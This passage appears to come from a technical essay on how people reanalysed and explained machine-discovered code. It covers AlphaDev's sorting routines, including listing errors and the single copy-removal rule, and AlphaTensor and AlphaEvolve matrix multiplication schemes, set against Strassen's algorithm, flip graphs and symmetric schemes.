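These papers print only selected results. Massalin's appendix is titled "More Interesting Results". The STOKE paper has 28 benchmarks and marks seven as having a new algorithm, but it prints the code for only four of the 28, including the linked list. Bansal and Aiken's system learned about 3,000 rewrites that save space and 2,100 that save time. Their paper prints seven "interesting" ones and explains two in detail.

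These examples could make superoptimized code look either harder or easier to read than it is. Authors like to print surprising programs, so the typical output may be duller and easier to read. They are also unlikely to print a program they tried and failed to understand, and none of these papers mentions one, so we don't know how many there were.

The papers also record machine time much better than human time. Warren reports that the search for absolute-value programs took 0.33 seconds, and Schkufza and colleagues plot how long STOKE spent on every benchmark. Bansal and Aiken do report that it took about two weeks to write the formulas describing Intel's instructions for their equivalence check. Nobody recorded how long it took to understand any of the programs, even signum.

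## Independent reanalysis of AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind announced AlphaDev in the journal *Nature* in June 2023. Within five days, a C programmer had run one of the published sorting listings and got a wrong answer. By 2024, two computer scientists had traced nearly all of AlphaDev's savings on fixed-length sorts to a single rule. These outsiders had only the published material, so they were closer to the position of a maintainer than Massalin or the STOKE team were.

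### A game of adding instructions

AlphaDev is an adaptation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess, Go and shogi. Mankowitz and colleagues turned programming into a single-player game. On each move, the player sees the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running it on test inputs, then adds one instruction to the end. AlphaDev wins if it finishes a correct and fast program before it runs out of moves, and a single bad instruction can ruin the whole program.

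The team compared the lengths of the results with those of the best human programs. Sort 3 handles exactly three numbers, while VarSort3 handles up to three:

| Task | Human benchmark | AlphaDev | Instructions saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| VarSort3 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| VarSort4 | 66 | 37 | 29 |
| VarSort5 | 115 | 63 | 52 |

The human programs for sorting a fixed number of items are sorting networks. AlphaDev's programs are close to that design, and their savings over it are small. The team's random search, modelled on STOKE, failed when it started from scratch. When it started from a sorting network's code, it found programs as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five numbers, so small edits to a network were enough to match those lengths.

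According to the paper's credits, seven people analysed the programs and helped prepare them for LLVM's C++ library. Even a head count is rare for this kind of work, although this one doesn't separate the analysis from the library work.

### The swap move and the copy move

Mankowitz and colleagues picked out two tricks in the fixed-length programs and explained them with formulas. Their network for three numbers first orders B and C, then A and C, then A and B. If A, B and C stand for the values after the first comparator, the other two comparators produce

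min(A, B, C),  max(min(A, C), B),  max(A, C)

The first comparator guarantees that B ≤ C, so the first output is just min(A, B). AlphaDev's version computes only that and needs one instruction fewer. The team named this the swap move.

The copy move comes from a network for eight numbers. Three of its comparators work on four values, and one of their outputs is max(B, min(A, C, D)). AlphaDev computes max(B, min(A, C)) instead. This gives the same result if D ≥ min(A, C), because D then doesn't affect the minimum. Mankowitz and colleagues write that "one can show" that this inequality holds inside the larger network, but they don't give the proof.

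In the DeepMind blog post *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) wrote that AlphaDev skips a step in a way that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut". They compared this shortcut to move 37, a baffling move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played while beating a champion Go player.

The formulas are correct, but they describe values, not instructions. The last comparator compares two registers whether its output is written as min(A, B, C) or min(A, B), so a reader has to look at the code to see why the second takes fewer instructions.

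### Routines with jumps

The variable-length programs are easier to explain, even though they save much more. The human-written VarSort4 checks how many numbers it has and then jumps to a separate sorting network for two, three or four. AlphaDev's version handles two numbers separately, but for three or four it sorts the first three before checking whether there is a fourth. If there is, a shortened routine puts it in its place among the other three.

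AlphaDev's VarSort4 sorts the first three numbers and then moves the fourth into place, much as people sort a hand of cards. The program is shorter because it uses the same code to sort three numbers whether the input has three or four, not because it makes fewer comparisons. Built from whole comparators, this approach would need three to sort the first three numbers and three more to place the fourth, while the best network for four numbers has five. When the team rewarded lower measured running time instead of shorter code, VarSort4 was about 5% faster than the human version. A flow chart with five or six boxes can explain the design, and a reader can then study each box separately.

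AlphaDev also found a trick that looks a lot like Massalin's, in a routine that decodes a compact number format called VarInt. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, and its leftmost bit is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. A decoder has to test the leftmost bit and then clear it, which normally takes two instructions.

AlphaDev's code uses one addition to clear the top bit of the latest byte and set a flag recording that the bit was there. After reading B bytes, it adds −2^(7B), as Mankowitz and colleagues explain in their supplement. For example, the first encoded byte of 300 is 172, and 172 − 128 = 44. The second byte contributes 2 × 128, which brings the total to 300. The same formula works for later bytes because each one is shifted seven bits further left than the one before.

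### A listing that didn't sort

In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), Justine Tunney, who writes a C library, translated DeepMind's listing for the swap move into real assembly code and ran it on the numbers 3, 1, 2. The output was 2, 1, 3, which Tunney wrote "looks like a mistake to me".

Here is the middle of that translation. P, Q and R start out as the inputs A, B and C, and the destination comes last:

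```
mov   R, S     S = C
cmp   P, R     compare C with A
cmovg P, R     R = smaller of A and C
cmovl P, S     S = larger of A and C
cmp   S, Q     compare B with S
cmovg Q, P     if B is larger, P = B
cmovg S, Q     if B is larger, Q = S
```

The program then writes R, Q and P back to memory in that order. With the input 3, 1, 2, R becomes 2 and S becomes 3. B is 1, which isn't larger than 3, so the last two instructions do nothing and the output is 2, 1, 3.

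Tunney found the explanation in the LLVM library's source code, where a comment says that the function assumes two of its three values are already in order. The listing contained only the last two comparators of a three-comparator network. Tunney added the missing comparator, and the program worked.

That explanation is right about the fragment, but it doesn't account for this failure. The last two inputs were 1 and 2, which are already in order. If they are out of order, as in 3, 2, 1, the translated fragment gives the correct answer.

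The cause is the notation. The supplement defines `cmp P, R` as comparing P with R, but an assembler that puts the destination last compares R with P. Under DeepMind's definition, the fragment leaves the three outputs of the swap move in P, Q and R. With such an assembler, every comparison is reversed, so the fragment requires B to be larger than C instead of smaller.

Tunney's translation also fails on some ties. It turns 1, 2, 2 into 1, 2, 1 because the last two instructions act only if B is strictly larger than S. Changing both conditions to "greater than or equal" fixes this.

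These are faults in the presentation. The complete 17-instruction program in the supplement has none of them and isn't hard to read. It orders the second and third inputs, orders the first input against the larger of the two, and then compares the first input directly with the smaller. Ullrich and Hack's 11-instruction kernel uses the same shortcut on different inputs, so the correctness argument for that kernel works here with the letters changed.

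Tunney's most useful contribution was probably to mark the instruction that AlphaDev had removed. In this part of the corrected program, `rax` and `rsi` hold B and C after the first comparator, and `rcx` holds A:

```
mov    rcx, rdx    rdx = A
cmp    rcx, rsi    compare C with A
cmovl  rsi, rdx    rdx = smaller of A and C
cmovl  rcx, rsi    rsi = larger of A and C
mov    rdx, rcx    AlphaDev leaves this out
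cmp    rax, rdx    compare rdx with B
cmovge rax, rcx    if rdx is at least B, rcx = B
cmovl  rax, rdx    if rdx is less than B, rdx = B
```

The program sorts correctly with or without the marked line. The line does change `rcx` whenever C is less than A, so Tunney's comment that it "looks like it's doing something, but it's actually doing nothing" isn't quite true. Tunney found by running the program that the line was safe to delete, but didn't explain why.

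Tunney also rewrote the library code in plain C. The version for five numbers is six lines long, with three calls to a function that orders two values and three calls to `PartialSort3`, which contains the swap move. Compiled for an ARM processor, those six lines use 11 registers. Tunney doubted that anyone could keep 11 variables in mind at once and thought the named function made the routine manageable. The function also makes the length easy to check, because each call saves one instruction and the three calls together reduce the total from 46 to 43, the length of the AlphaDev program that the team translated for the library.

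### One rule for the missing copies

In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) compared AlphaDev's programs with sorting networks that they had translated into machine code one comparator at a time. They found that the two matched, except that AlphaDev's programs sometimes left out the copy at the start of a comparator.

Suppose a comparator has to order P and Q, where P is the smaller of two earlier values, X and Y. The comparator normally copies P into a spare register, which will end up holding the smaller of P and Q. If Q is smaller, Q overwrites the copy, so the copy matters only when P is less than Q. But X may still be in its old register, and if X equals P whenever P is less than Q, the comparator can use that register as its spare and skip the copy.

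Tunney's account is missing the following argument. For three inputs, P is the smaller of A and C, X is A, Y is C and Q is B. If P is less than B, it is also less than C, because the first comparator guaranteed that B ≤ C. P is either A or C, so it must be A, which `rcx` already holds.

The condition can be made simpler. The old register holds the wrong value only if Y is smaller than both X and Q, so the copy is unnecessary whenever

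Y ≥ min(X, Q)

In the copy move, the second of the three comparators has X = A, Y = D and Q = C. The condition becomes D ≥ min(A, C), which is the inequality Mankowitz and colleagues printed. The swap move and the copy move are the same move, although DeepMind named and explained them separately.

It would be tempting to write a program that looks for the arrangement of comparators in the three-input network and deletes the copy wherever it finds one. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp show that this would miss some savings, with an example that has only five inputs. In its last comparator, Q is the larger of two values, U and V. Neither was compared with Y in the way the simple pattern requires, but both are still at most Y:

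- U and Y are the smaller and larger outputs of the same comparator, so U ≤ Y.
- V is the smaller of an earlier pair. The larger of that pair went into the comparator that produced Y, and Y is the larger output of that comparator, so V ≤ Y.

Q is therefore at most Y, so the copy can be removed. A person can follow this argument without much trouble, but it involves five comparators, and larger networks need longer chains of reasoning.

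Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp therefore use a solver to look for inputs that would break the rule at each comparator. They proved that the solver only has to check inputs made up of zeros and ones. If some set of numbers breaks the rule, replacing every number up to P with 0 and every larger number with 1 gives another set that breaks it. This restriction made the check at least ten times faster for the larger networks.

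Here are the total lengths for the networks that AlphaDev also attempted:

| Inputs | One comparator at a time | AlphaDev | Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| 7 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| 8 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

The result for seven inputs is the best evidence that this rule is general and doesn't just describe AlphaDev's output, because that result includes two savings that AlphaDev missed.

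AlphaDev did better with five inputs because it reused a register that held a value loaded from memory. The other program doesn't try such reuse. In DeepMind's listing, this appears to be the register that holds the fifth input, e. The code must compare s, the smallest of the first four inputs, with the smaller of e and M, where M is the larger of the third and fourth inputs. Since s can't be greater than M, comparing it with e alone gives the same answer. This saving therefore has much the same explanation as the others.

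Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp then applied the rule to networks with up to 128 inputs, and the number of removable copies grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. For 32 inputs they could remove at least 17 instructions, only about 2% of the program. The shorter programs also need more registers, because old values have to stay available longer.

Their 15-page paper appeared about a year after AlphaDev's announcement. Much of it is about making the solver fast enough for large networks, and the rule takes up a paragraph.

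### All the shortest kernels for three numbers

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp started from AlphaDev's programs, while Ullrich and Hack ran their own search on an ordinary notebook computer. The search took 97 milliseconds to find a kernel for sorting three numbers, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. By their figures, AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours, respectively, on DeepMind's specialized hardware.

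The reanalysis listed every kernel that sorts three numbers in the minimum of 11 instructions. It found 5,602, which use only 23 different combinations of instructions. Most of the variety comes from renaming registers or reordering instructions that don't affect each other, so understanding all of them would take far less reading than 5,602 unrelated kernels would.

A two-week search of all possible 19-instruction programs proved that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions. Five ordinary comparators also take 20, so the sorting network built from them is already as short as possible. The reanalysis also found about 2.2 million other 20-instruction programs, which a maintainer can ignore unless one turns out to be faster.

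They also tried vector instructions that compute the smaller or larger of two values directly. A comparator then takes three instructions, so the three-input network takes nine. Their search found a kernel with eight, which relies on this identity:

min(a, min(b, c)) = min(min(max(c, b), a), min(b, c))

It holds because max(c, b) is never less than min(b, c), so including it can't lower the result. The missing instruction is again a copy. Ullrich and Hack note that ordinary compiler methods for removing copies can't remove this one, because doing so depends on what the instructions compute, not just on where the values go.

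Their lengths look quite different from AlphaDev's, but only because they assume the numbers are already in registers. AlphaDev's programs also load each number from memory and store it back, which adds two instructions per number:

| Numbers | AlphaDev's total | Loads and stores | Remainder | Ullrich and Hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 11, proved minimal |
| 4 | 28 | 8 | 20 | 20, proved minimal |
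| 5 | 42 | 10 | 32 | about 33 |

The 17-instruction program in the supplement has seven loads and stores because it loads one number twice instead of copying it between registers. The extra load replaces a copy, so the comparison in the first row still works. But DeepMind's paper lists a search rule that allows AlphaDev to read each memory location only once, and the extra load breaks it.

Ullrich and Hack give about 33 instructions, not counting loads and stores, as the optimal size for sorting five numbers, but they don't prove it. DeepMind's 42-instruction program has five loads, five stores and 32 other instructions, so 33 can't be the minimum. The 43-instruction program that DeepMind used for the library does have 33 instructions besides its loads and stores.

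DeepMind's supplement includes a program for sorting four numbers that is shorter than the proved minimum, so it can't be correct. It has 26 instructions, or 18 without the loads and stores. It correctly sorts every input made of zeros and ones, but given 4, 3, 2, 1, it returns 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2.

Mankowitz and colleagues deliberately printed the program as a counterexample to testing with only zeros and ones. They then proved that such tests are enough if every conditional move involves only values that lie between the two numbers last compared. For six to eight numbers, they allowed AlphaDev to build only programs that meet a condition of this kind. They accepted that this might rule out some shorter programs because checking would take much less computation.

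### Neri's shorter programs

Neri published two programs that sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions, although Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that a brute-force search of more than three days had proved that no such program exists.

The 14-instruction program has a loop. It orders the first two numbers and compares the larger with the third. If they are in order, it stops. Otherwise it swaps them, which puts the largest number last, and repeats the loop once. The program is shorter because it uses the same comparator twice, and the argument for its correctness is very simple.

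The 15-instruction program has no jumps. It makes three comparisons, packs the yes-or-no answers into one number, and uses a 24-byte table to convert that number into the correct position of each input. Two of the eight combinations of answers are impossible, and Neri filled their table entries with 9s. The program never reads these entries, but someone who sees the table without this explanation might wonder what the 9s do.

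This program also has an error, and the comments beside every instruction hide it. The comment on the first comparison gives the equivalent C as `b < a`. The inputs are ordinary C integers, which can be negative, but the program reads the result of each comparison from the carry flag, which is correct only for unsigned numbers. It therefore treats −1 as 4,294,967,295. As printed, it turns −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, −1. It works if none of the inputs is negative, or if all of them are. AlphaDev's program handles negative numbers correctly, so the two programs are not quite equivalent.

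Ullrich and Hack presume that DeepMind's brute-force search covered only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Their own search confirmed the minimum program length for those instructions, and Neri's programs don't contradict it because they use other instructions. DeepMind's original claim was too broad because it didn't name the instructions. Massalin's multiplication by 625 had the same limitation.

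Neri also wrote an 18-instruction version in plain C, with three ordinary comparators and one line of C per instruction. AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took 6% to 29% longer than this version in Neri's benchmarks, depending on the processor and compiler.

### The dispute over novelty and speed

Two days after the announcement, the web developer Bjarnason (2023) shared a criticism of the work in *AlphaDev uncovered new sorting algorithms that led to improvements in the LLVM*. The critic, who claimed to know about sorting, said that "No new algorithms were uncovered" and denied that the work had led to the improvements DeepMind claimed.

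The first complaint is mostly fair for the fixed-length programs, which are known sorting networks with up to four copy instructions removed. Nobody seems to have published the rule for removing them before, so AlphaDev did find something new, but it's closer to a compiler optimization than to a new way of sorting. VarSort4 has a more original structure, although inserting one number into a sorted list is a textbook method.

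This familiarity is probably also why people could explain the programs so quickly. Tunney and the others already knew what a comparator looks like in machine code, so they only had to explain the few places where a program differed. A program of the same length with no recognizable comparators could have been much harder to explain.

DeepMind's own figures show that the missing copies can't explain most of the speedup. AlphaDev's program for four numbers is no shorter than the human network, but the library sorted four numbers 57% to 75% faster after the team replaced its routine. The old library code used conditional jumps and the new code doesn't. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the removal of jumps and the swap move.

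AlphaDev's routines have had mixed results inside complete sorting programs. Tunney's sorting function processed 255 megabytes per second with the new routines and 275 without them. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that quicksort ran up to 1.25 times as fast on random arrays of 10,000 elements, with smaller gains on larger arrays.

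Ullrich and Hack tested how much speed a programmer would give up by choosing readable code. They wrote a three-number sort using the C++ library's standard swap function and compared it with AlphaDev's program and all 5,602 of their shortest kernels. Inside quicksort, the best kernel took 759 milliseconds, the handwritten version 778 and AlphaDev's 787. Inside mergesort, the best kernel took 1,223 milliseconds, AlphaDev's 1,297 and the handwritten version 1,318. The handwritten version was about 3% slower than the best kernel in the first test and 8% slower in the second. The slowest 11-instruction kernel was slower than the handwritten version in both tests.

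## Mathematical analysis of AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication schemes

Readers of AlphaTensor's results had fewer familiar structures to compare them with than readers of AlphaDev's sorting programs, which resembled known networks. AlphaTensor, which DeepMind announced eight months before AlphaDev, searches for ways to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. Its best-known result is a list of 47 products that looks arbitrary. Four years of follow-up work have produced far more such lists than explanations of them.

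### Strassen's seven products

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, combines each row of A with each column of B. The top-left entry of the result is c11 = a11b11 + a12b21. The result has four entries, and each needs two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
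m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4
c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

This is a multiplication scheme, a list of products and sums that together multiply two matrices of a fixed size. To check the first output, expand the brackets in the four products it uses:

```
 m1 =  a11b11 + a11b22 + a22b11 + a22b22
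 m4 =  a22b21 - a22b11
-m5 = -a11b22 - a12b22
 m7 =  a12b21 + a12b22 - a22b21 - a22b22
```

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs and leave a11b11 + a12b21, which is correct.

The rank of a matrix multiplication problem is the smallest number of products a scheme for it can use. Mathematicians have proved that the rank for 2×2 matrices is seven. They call a scheme with 47 products a rank-47 scheme, though it shows only that the problem's rank is at most 47.

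The saving of one multiplication in eight compounds for larger matrices, because the entries can themselves be matrices. A programmer can cut two large matrices into four blocks each, multiply them with seven block multiplications, and do each block multiplication the same way. The number of multiplications for N×N matrices then grows like N^2.81, compared with N³ for the usual method. For 4×4 matrices, nesting Strassen's scheme inside itself takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while the usual method takes 64.

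Expanding brackets is enough to verify a scheme of any size. For each entry of A, entry of B and output, the checker adds up the coefficients of the two entries' product in that output. The total has to be 1 if the product belongs there and 0 if it doesn't. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) gives the general form of these conditions, called the Brent equations. A 2×2 scheme has 64 of them and a 4×4 scheme has 4,096, which a computer can check exactly in well under a second. The check doesn't rely on sample inputs, which can miss errors, as happened with STOKE, or on a description of a processor, which could be wrong.

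The check establishes correctness by showing that the unwanted terms cancel, but it doesn't explain why seven products are enough to make them cancel.

### How long it took to explain seven products

Strassen's scheme is a good baseline because a person found it and many people then tried to explain it. Grochow and Moore (2017) recount in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm* that Strassen was trying to prove that no such scheme existed. In his original paper, Strassen listed the products and remarked that "one easily sees" that they work.

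*Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (Ikenmeyer and Lysikov, 2017) mentions more than a dozen later accounts of the algorithm. In 1971 Noël Gastinel published a proof that was much easier to follow. Others drew diagrams or related the scheme to a fast method for multiplying polynomials. In 1978 Hans de Groote proved that all seven-product schemes are the same up to a change of coordinates, so an explanation of one applies to all of them. Michael Clausen described the scheme's symmetry in 1988.

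Grochow and Moore weren't satisfied with these. They thought that most of the earlier accounts depended on ad hoc constructions or unilluminating calculations. Their own explanation uses an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Let w1, w2 and w3 be the arrows from the centre to the corners, each of length 1. In the notation of ordinary matrices, their scheme comes out as

```
AB = tr(A) tr(B) I + 8/27 × (sum of six terms p q M)

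p = (wk - wi)ᵀ A wi     a number that depends on A
q = (wi - wj)ᵀ B wj     a number that depends on B
M = wk (wj - wk)ᵀ       a fixed matrix
```

Here tr(A), the trace, is the sum of A's diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. There is one term for each choice of the corners i, j and k.

The argument has three steps:

- The corners are evenly spread, so the matrices w1w1ᵀ, w2w2ᵀ and w3w3ᵀ add up to a multiple of I. This makes it possible to write AB as a sum over all 27 choices of three corners.
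- Replacing some of the corners with differences between corners, as in p, q and M, adds extra terms. In all but one kind of extra term, some corner appears only once. The three corners add up to zero, so those terms vanish from the sum. The remaining kind gives the product of the traces.
- The difference between a corner and itself is zero, so any choice that repeats a corner also vanishes. That leaves the six orderings of three different corners.

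Six products plus the product of the traces makes seven.

The same argument works for n×n matrices of any size, with a shape that has n + 1 evenly spaced corners in place of the triangle. The resulting scheme has n³ − n + 1 products. The argument explains the 2×2 case very clearly, but it doesn't lead to the best known schemes for the next two sizes. It gives 25 products for 3×3 matrices, where the best known scheme has 23, and 61 for 4×4, where nesting Strassen's scheme needs only 49.

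The triangle argument also needs to divide by 2, so it doesn't work in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov's proof works there too. They write each input as a combination of four carefully chosen matrices and make a 4×4 table of the products of those four. Three of the 16 entries are zero. The other 13 contain only seven different matrices, ignoring signs. Six of these appear twice, each time in the same row or column, so one multiplication can handle both.

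Grochow and Moore had called this table's pattern "seemingly magical", because the proof shows that the pattern exists but not why anyone should expect it. So specialists didn't entirely agree on what counts as an explanation, even for a scheme with only seven products. An easier proof took about two years to appear, the symmetry took 19, and the triangle argument in its simplest form took 48. These are gaps between publications, so they overstate the time anyone spent working on the problem.

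### Forty-seven products modulo 2

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for schemes into a single-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional table of the totals that the Brent equations require, with 16 × 16 × 16 cells for 4×4 matrices. Each move adds one product to the scheme and subtracts that product's contribution from the table. The player wins by reducing every cell to zero, which guarantees that the scheme is correct. The player loses a point per move, so shorter schemes score better.

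AlphaTensor plays this game with a neural network similar to AlphaDev's, trained for a week. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a scheme with 47 products, the first improvement in about 50 years on Strassen's 49 for that arithmetic. The paper lists all 47 products but does not explain why 47 are enough.

The same month, Kauers and Moosbauer posted more schemes of this kind in a reply, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm* (2022), whose title consists of the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors. The paper prints each product of a 4×4 scheme as a row of three grids of 0s and 1s. Row 17 adds up ten entries of A, multiplies the total by the single entry b42, and adds the result to four of the 16 outputs. In row 15, the first grid has six 1s, the second has seven and the third has ten. The rows don't show why those entries go together, and a reader who changed one digit could not predict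 which others to change.

AlphaTensor also searched in ordinary arithmetic. It didn't get below 49 products for 4×4 matrices, but it found more than 14,000 different schemes with 49. People previously knew of only one, Strassen's scheme nested in itself. Fawzi and colleagues counted two schemes as different only if no symmetry turns one into the other, so these aren't trivial variations like most of the 5,602 sorting kernels that Ullrich and Hack listed. A reader who understands Strassen's seven products can understand all 49 in the nested scheme, but the other schemes don't have that nested structure. Schemes of the same length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to explain, as Warren's two bit-swapping programs do.

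In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on a particular chip. The resulting schemes use more additions than Strassen's nested scheme but run faster. They traced the speedup to the compiler, which could merge the additions into fewer operations. The schemes would look wasteful to someone who read only the algebra and didn't consider the compiler.

### A formula from four small examples

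One of AlphaTensor's results did lead people to a general rule. The task was to multiply a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector. In a skew-symmetric matrix, each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, and the diagonal is zero. For n = 3 the task looks like this:

```
|  0   a   b |   | x |     | ay + bz  |
| -a   0   c | × | y |  =  | cz - ax  |
| -b  -c   0 |   | z |     | -bx - cy |
```

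AlphaTensor found schemes for multiplying an n × n skew-symmetric matrix by a vector for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. Fawzi and colleagues displayed the coefficients as coloured grids, noticed a pattern, extended it to every n and proved that the resulting algorithm works. It needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, which is 5 for n = 3 and 54 for n = 10, compared with 6 and 90 for the obvious method. For large n, it needs about half as many multiplications as the best earlier algorithm, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

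The reason takes only a few lines. For n = 3, these five products are enough:

a(y − x), b(z − x), c(z − y), x(a + b), y(c − a)

The first output is a(y − x) + b(z − x) + x(a + b), which simplifies to ay + bz. The second is a(y − x) + c(z − y) + y(c − a), which simplifies to cz − ax. Both outputs can use the product a(y − x) because swapping the roles of the first two rows changes the sign of both factors, leaving the product the same. The third output would need a sixth product, −z(b + c), but this equals minus the sum of the other five.

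In general, there is one product for each pair of rows and one for each single row, minus the one that needs no separate multiplication. The total is n(n − 1)/2 + n − 1, which matches the formula.

Several things made this example generalize. The team had solutions for four consecutive sizes to compare, and every coefficient was 0, 1 or −1. There are only two kinds of product, those that depend on one row and those that depend on a pair of rows. Going from n to n + 1 therefore adds n + 1 products of the same two kinds. The old products for pairs of rows don't change, and each old single-row product gains one more matrix entry in its sum.

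Square matrices have no such series. The fewest multiplications known modulo 2 are 7 for 2×2 matrices, 23 for 3×3 and 47 for 4×4, and only the 7 is known to be the minimum. Kauers and Moosbauer give 19 as the best lower bound for 3×3 matrices. If 23 or 47 isn't optimal, a reader looking for a pattern across the three counts may be looking for one that doesn't exist.

AlphaTensor also found schemes for cyclic convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers that is common in signal processing. Fawzi and colleagues recognized these schemes as the discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool for this job, from their coefficients, which were all powers of a single number. Here too, people could recognize the result mainly because they already knew the method.

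### Flip graphs

Kauers and Moosbauer took a much simpler approach to finding schemes. They started with a correct scheme, such as the usual method, and made random changes that kept it correct. The main change is a flip. Suppose two products, F × G and F × H, share the factor F from A. A flip replaces the first with F × (G + H). Every output that used the first product now has an extra F × H, so the flip also subtracts the second product from those outputs.

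Flips don't change the number of products, but they sometimes lead to a scheme with a redundant product. For instance, if a scheme contains F × G, F × H and F × (G + H), the third is the sum of the first two and can be removed. A flip graph shows all the schemes and the flips and removals that connect them.

For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the map around the usual method has 272 schemes, and Strassen's is eight steps from the usual method. Kauers and Moosbauer call this "a new explanation for the existence of Strassen's algorithm", which seems reasonable. Someone could write out the eight steps on about a page and check each one separately, as with the replacement rules in Bansal and Aiken's walkthrough. The reader would then have a derivation of Strassen's scheme, but not a reason why a shorter scheme should be eight steps away.

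For 4×4 matrices, the walk from 64 products to 47 has to remove 17, and the search allows up to a million random steps for each removal. Such a path is technically a derivation too, but nobody is going to read it. In practice, the method gives people more tables. Kauers and Moosbauer found over 100,000 schemes with 47 products modulo 2. They also started a search from AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme for 5×5 matrices, which didn't require understanding the scheme, and got down to 95 within seconds.

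Their work did produce one clue about the 47 products. They tried to convert each scheme to ordinary arithmetic one binary digit at a time. A scheme modulo 2 gives the last digit of every coefficient, and linear equations determine whether suitable values exist for the next digit to the left. For all 100,000 schemes, these equations had no solution, so none could be extended to a scheme modulo 4, which is the first step of the conversion.

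These schemes depend on 1 + 1 = 0. An argument that used only ordinary algebra would also work modulo 4, so any explanation of the schemes must use 1 + 1 = 0, which narrows the search for one a little. This doesn't prove that ordinary arithmetic needs more than 47 products, because a completely different scheme could exist.

In *Flip Graphs for Polynomial Multiplication*, Chen and Kauers (2025) return to a well-understood problem with the stated purpose of learning about flip graphs rather than polynomials. They show how flips lead to Karatsuba's method, which multiplies two polynomials of the form a + bx with three multiplications instead of four.

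### Searching only for symmetric schemes

Looking only for symmetric schemes is one way to get more readable ones. Grochow and Moore (2016), in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits*, required their schemes to stay the same under a chosen set of symmetries. This left so few unknowns that they could solve for the coefficients by hand for 2×2 to 5×5 matrices. The triangle argument came out of this work.

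The advantage is a shorter description. In the 61-product scheme for 4×4 matrices, one formula generates 60 of the products, one for each ordered choice of three of the five corners, and the last is the product of the two matrices' traces. A reader can therefore understand the whole scheme by understanding the formula. The scheme uses 12 more multiplications than Strassen's nested scheme, so nobody would use it. None of the schemes found this way improved on known records.

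Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole later combined symmetry with flip graphs to find new schemes, and *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) followed up on their results. Symmetry makes a scheme shorter to write down, but it doesn't necessarily explain how many products the scheme uses. Kauers and Moosbauer had already noticed that large parts of the flip graph for 3×3 matrices are highly symmetric, and listed the significance of this as an open question.

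### From 49 products to 48

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models write and revise search programs, found a 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices. Unlike the 47-product scheme, it isn't restricted to arithmetic modulo 2, and its coefficients include complex numbers.

People had multiplied 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications long before this, but with a restriction. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

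a1b1 + a2b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1a2 − b1b2

The right side has three multiplications and the left side has only two, but a1a2 depends only on a row of A and b1b2 only on a column of B, so the program can compute each once and reuse it. A 4×4 product needs two mixed products for each of the 16 outputs, two products for each of the four rows, and two for each of the four columns, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications.

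The explanation fits on one line, and a reader can use it to work out the saving for any size. But the trick doesn't work on blocks. Expanding the right side gives b2a2 where the identity needs a2b2, and these are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. *New 4x4 algorithm found*, a discussion on the Julia programming language's forum, quotes a footnote in which the AlphaEvolve team makes the same point about earlier algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications. In Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's schemes, the factor from A always comes first, so they work on blocks.

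Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon removed the complex numbers. Their 2025 paper, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gives a version with only rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions). According to *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), they applied symmetries to AlphaEvolve's scheme, guided by problem-specific heuristics. The 2026 paper also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a complex scheme to be convertible in this way. This condition may explain why the square root of −1 was unnecessary, but not why there are 48 products. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists further variants from 2026, including one with the fewest total operations known.

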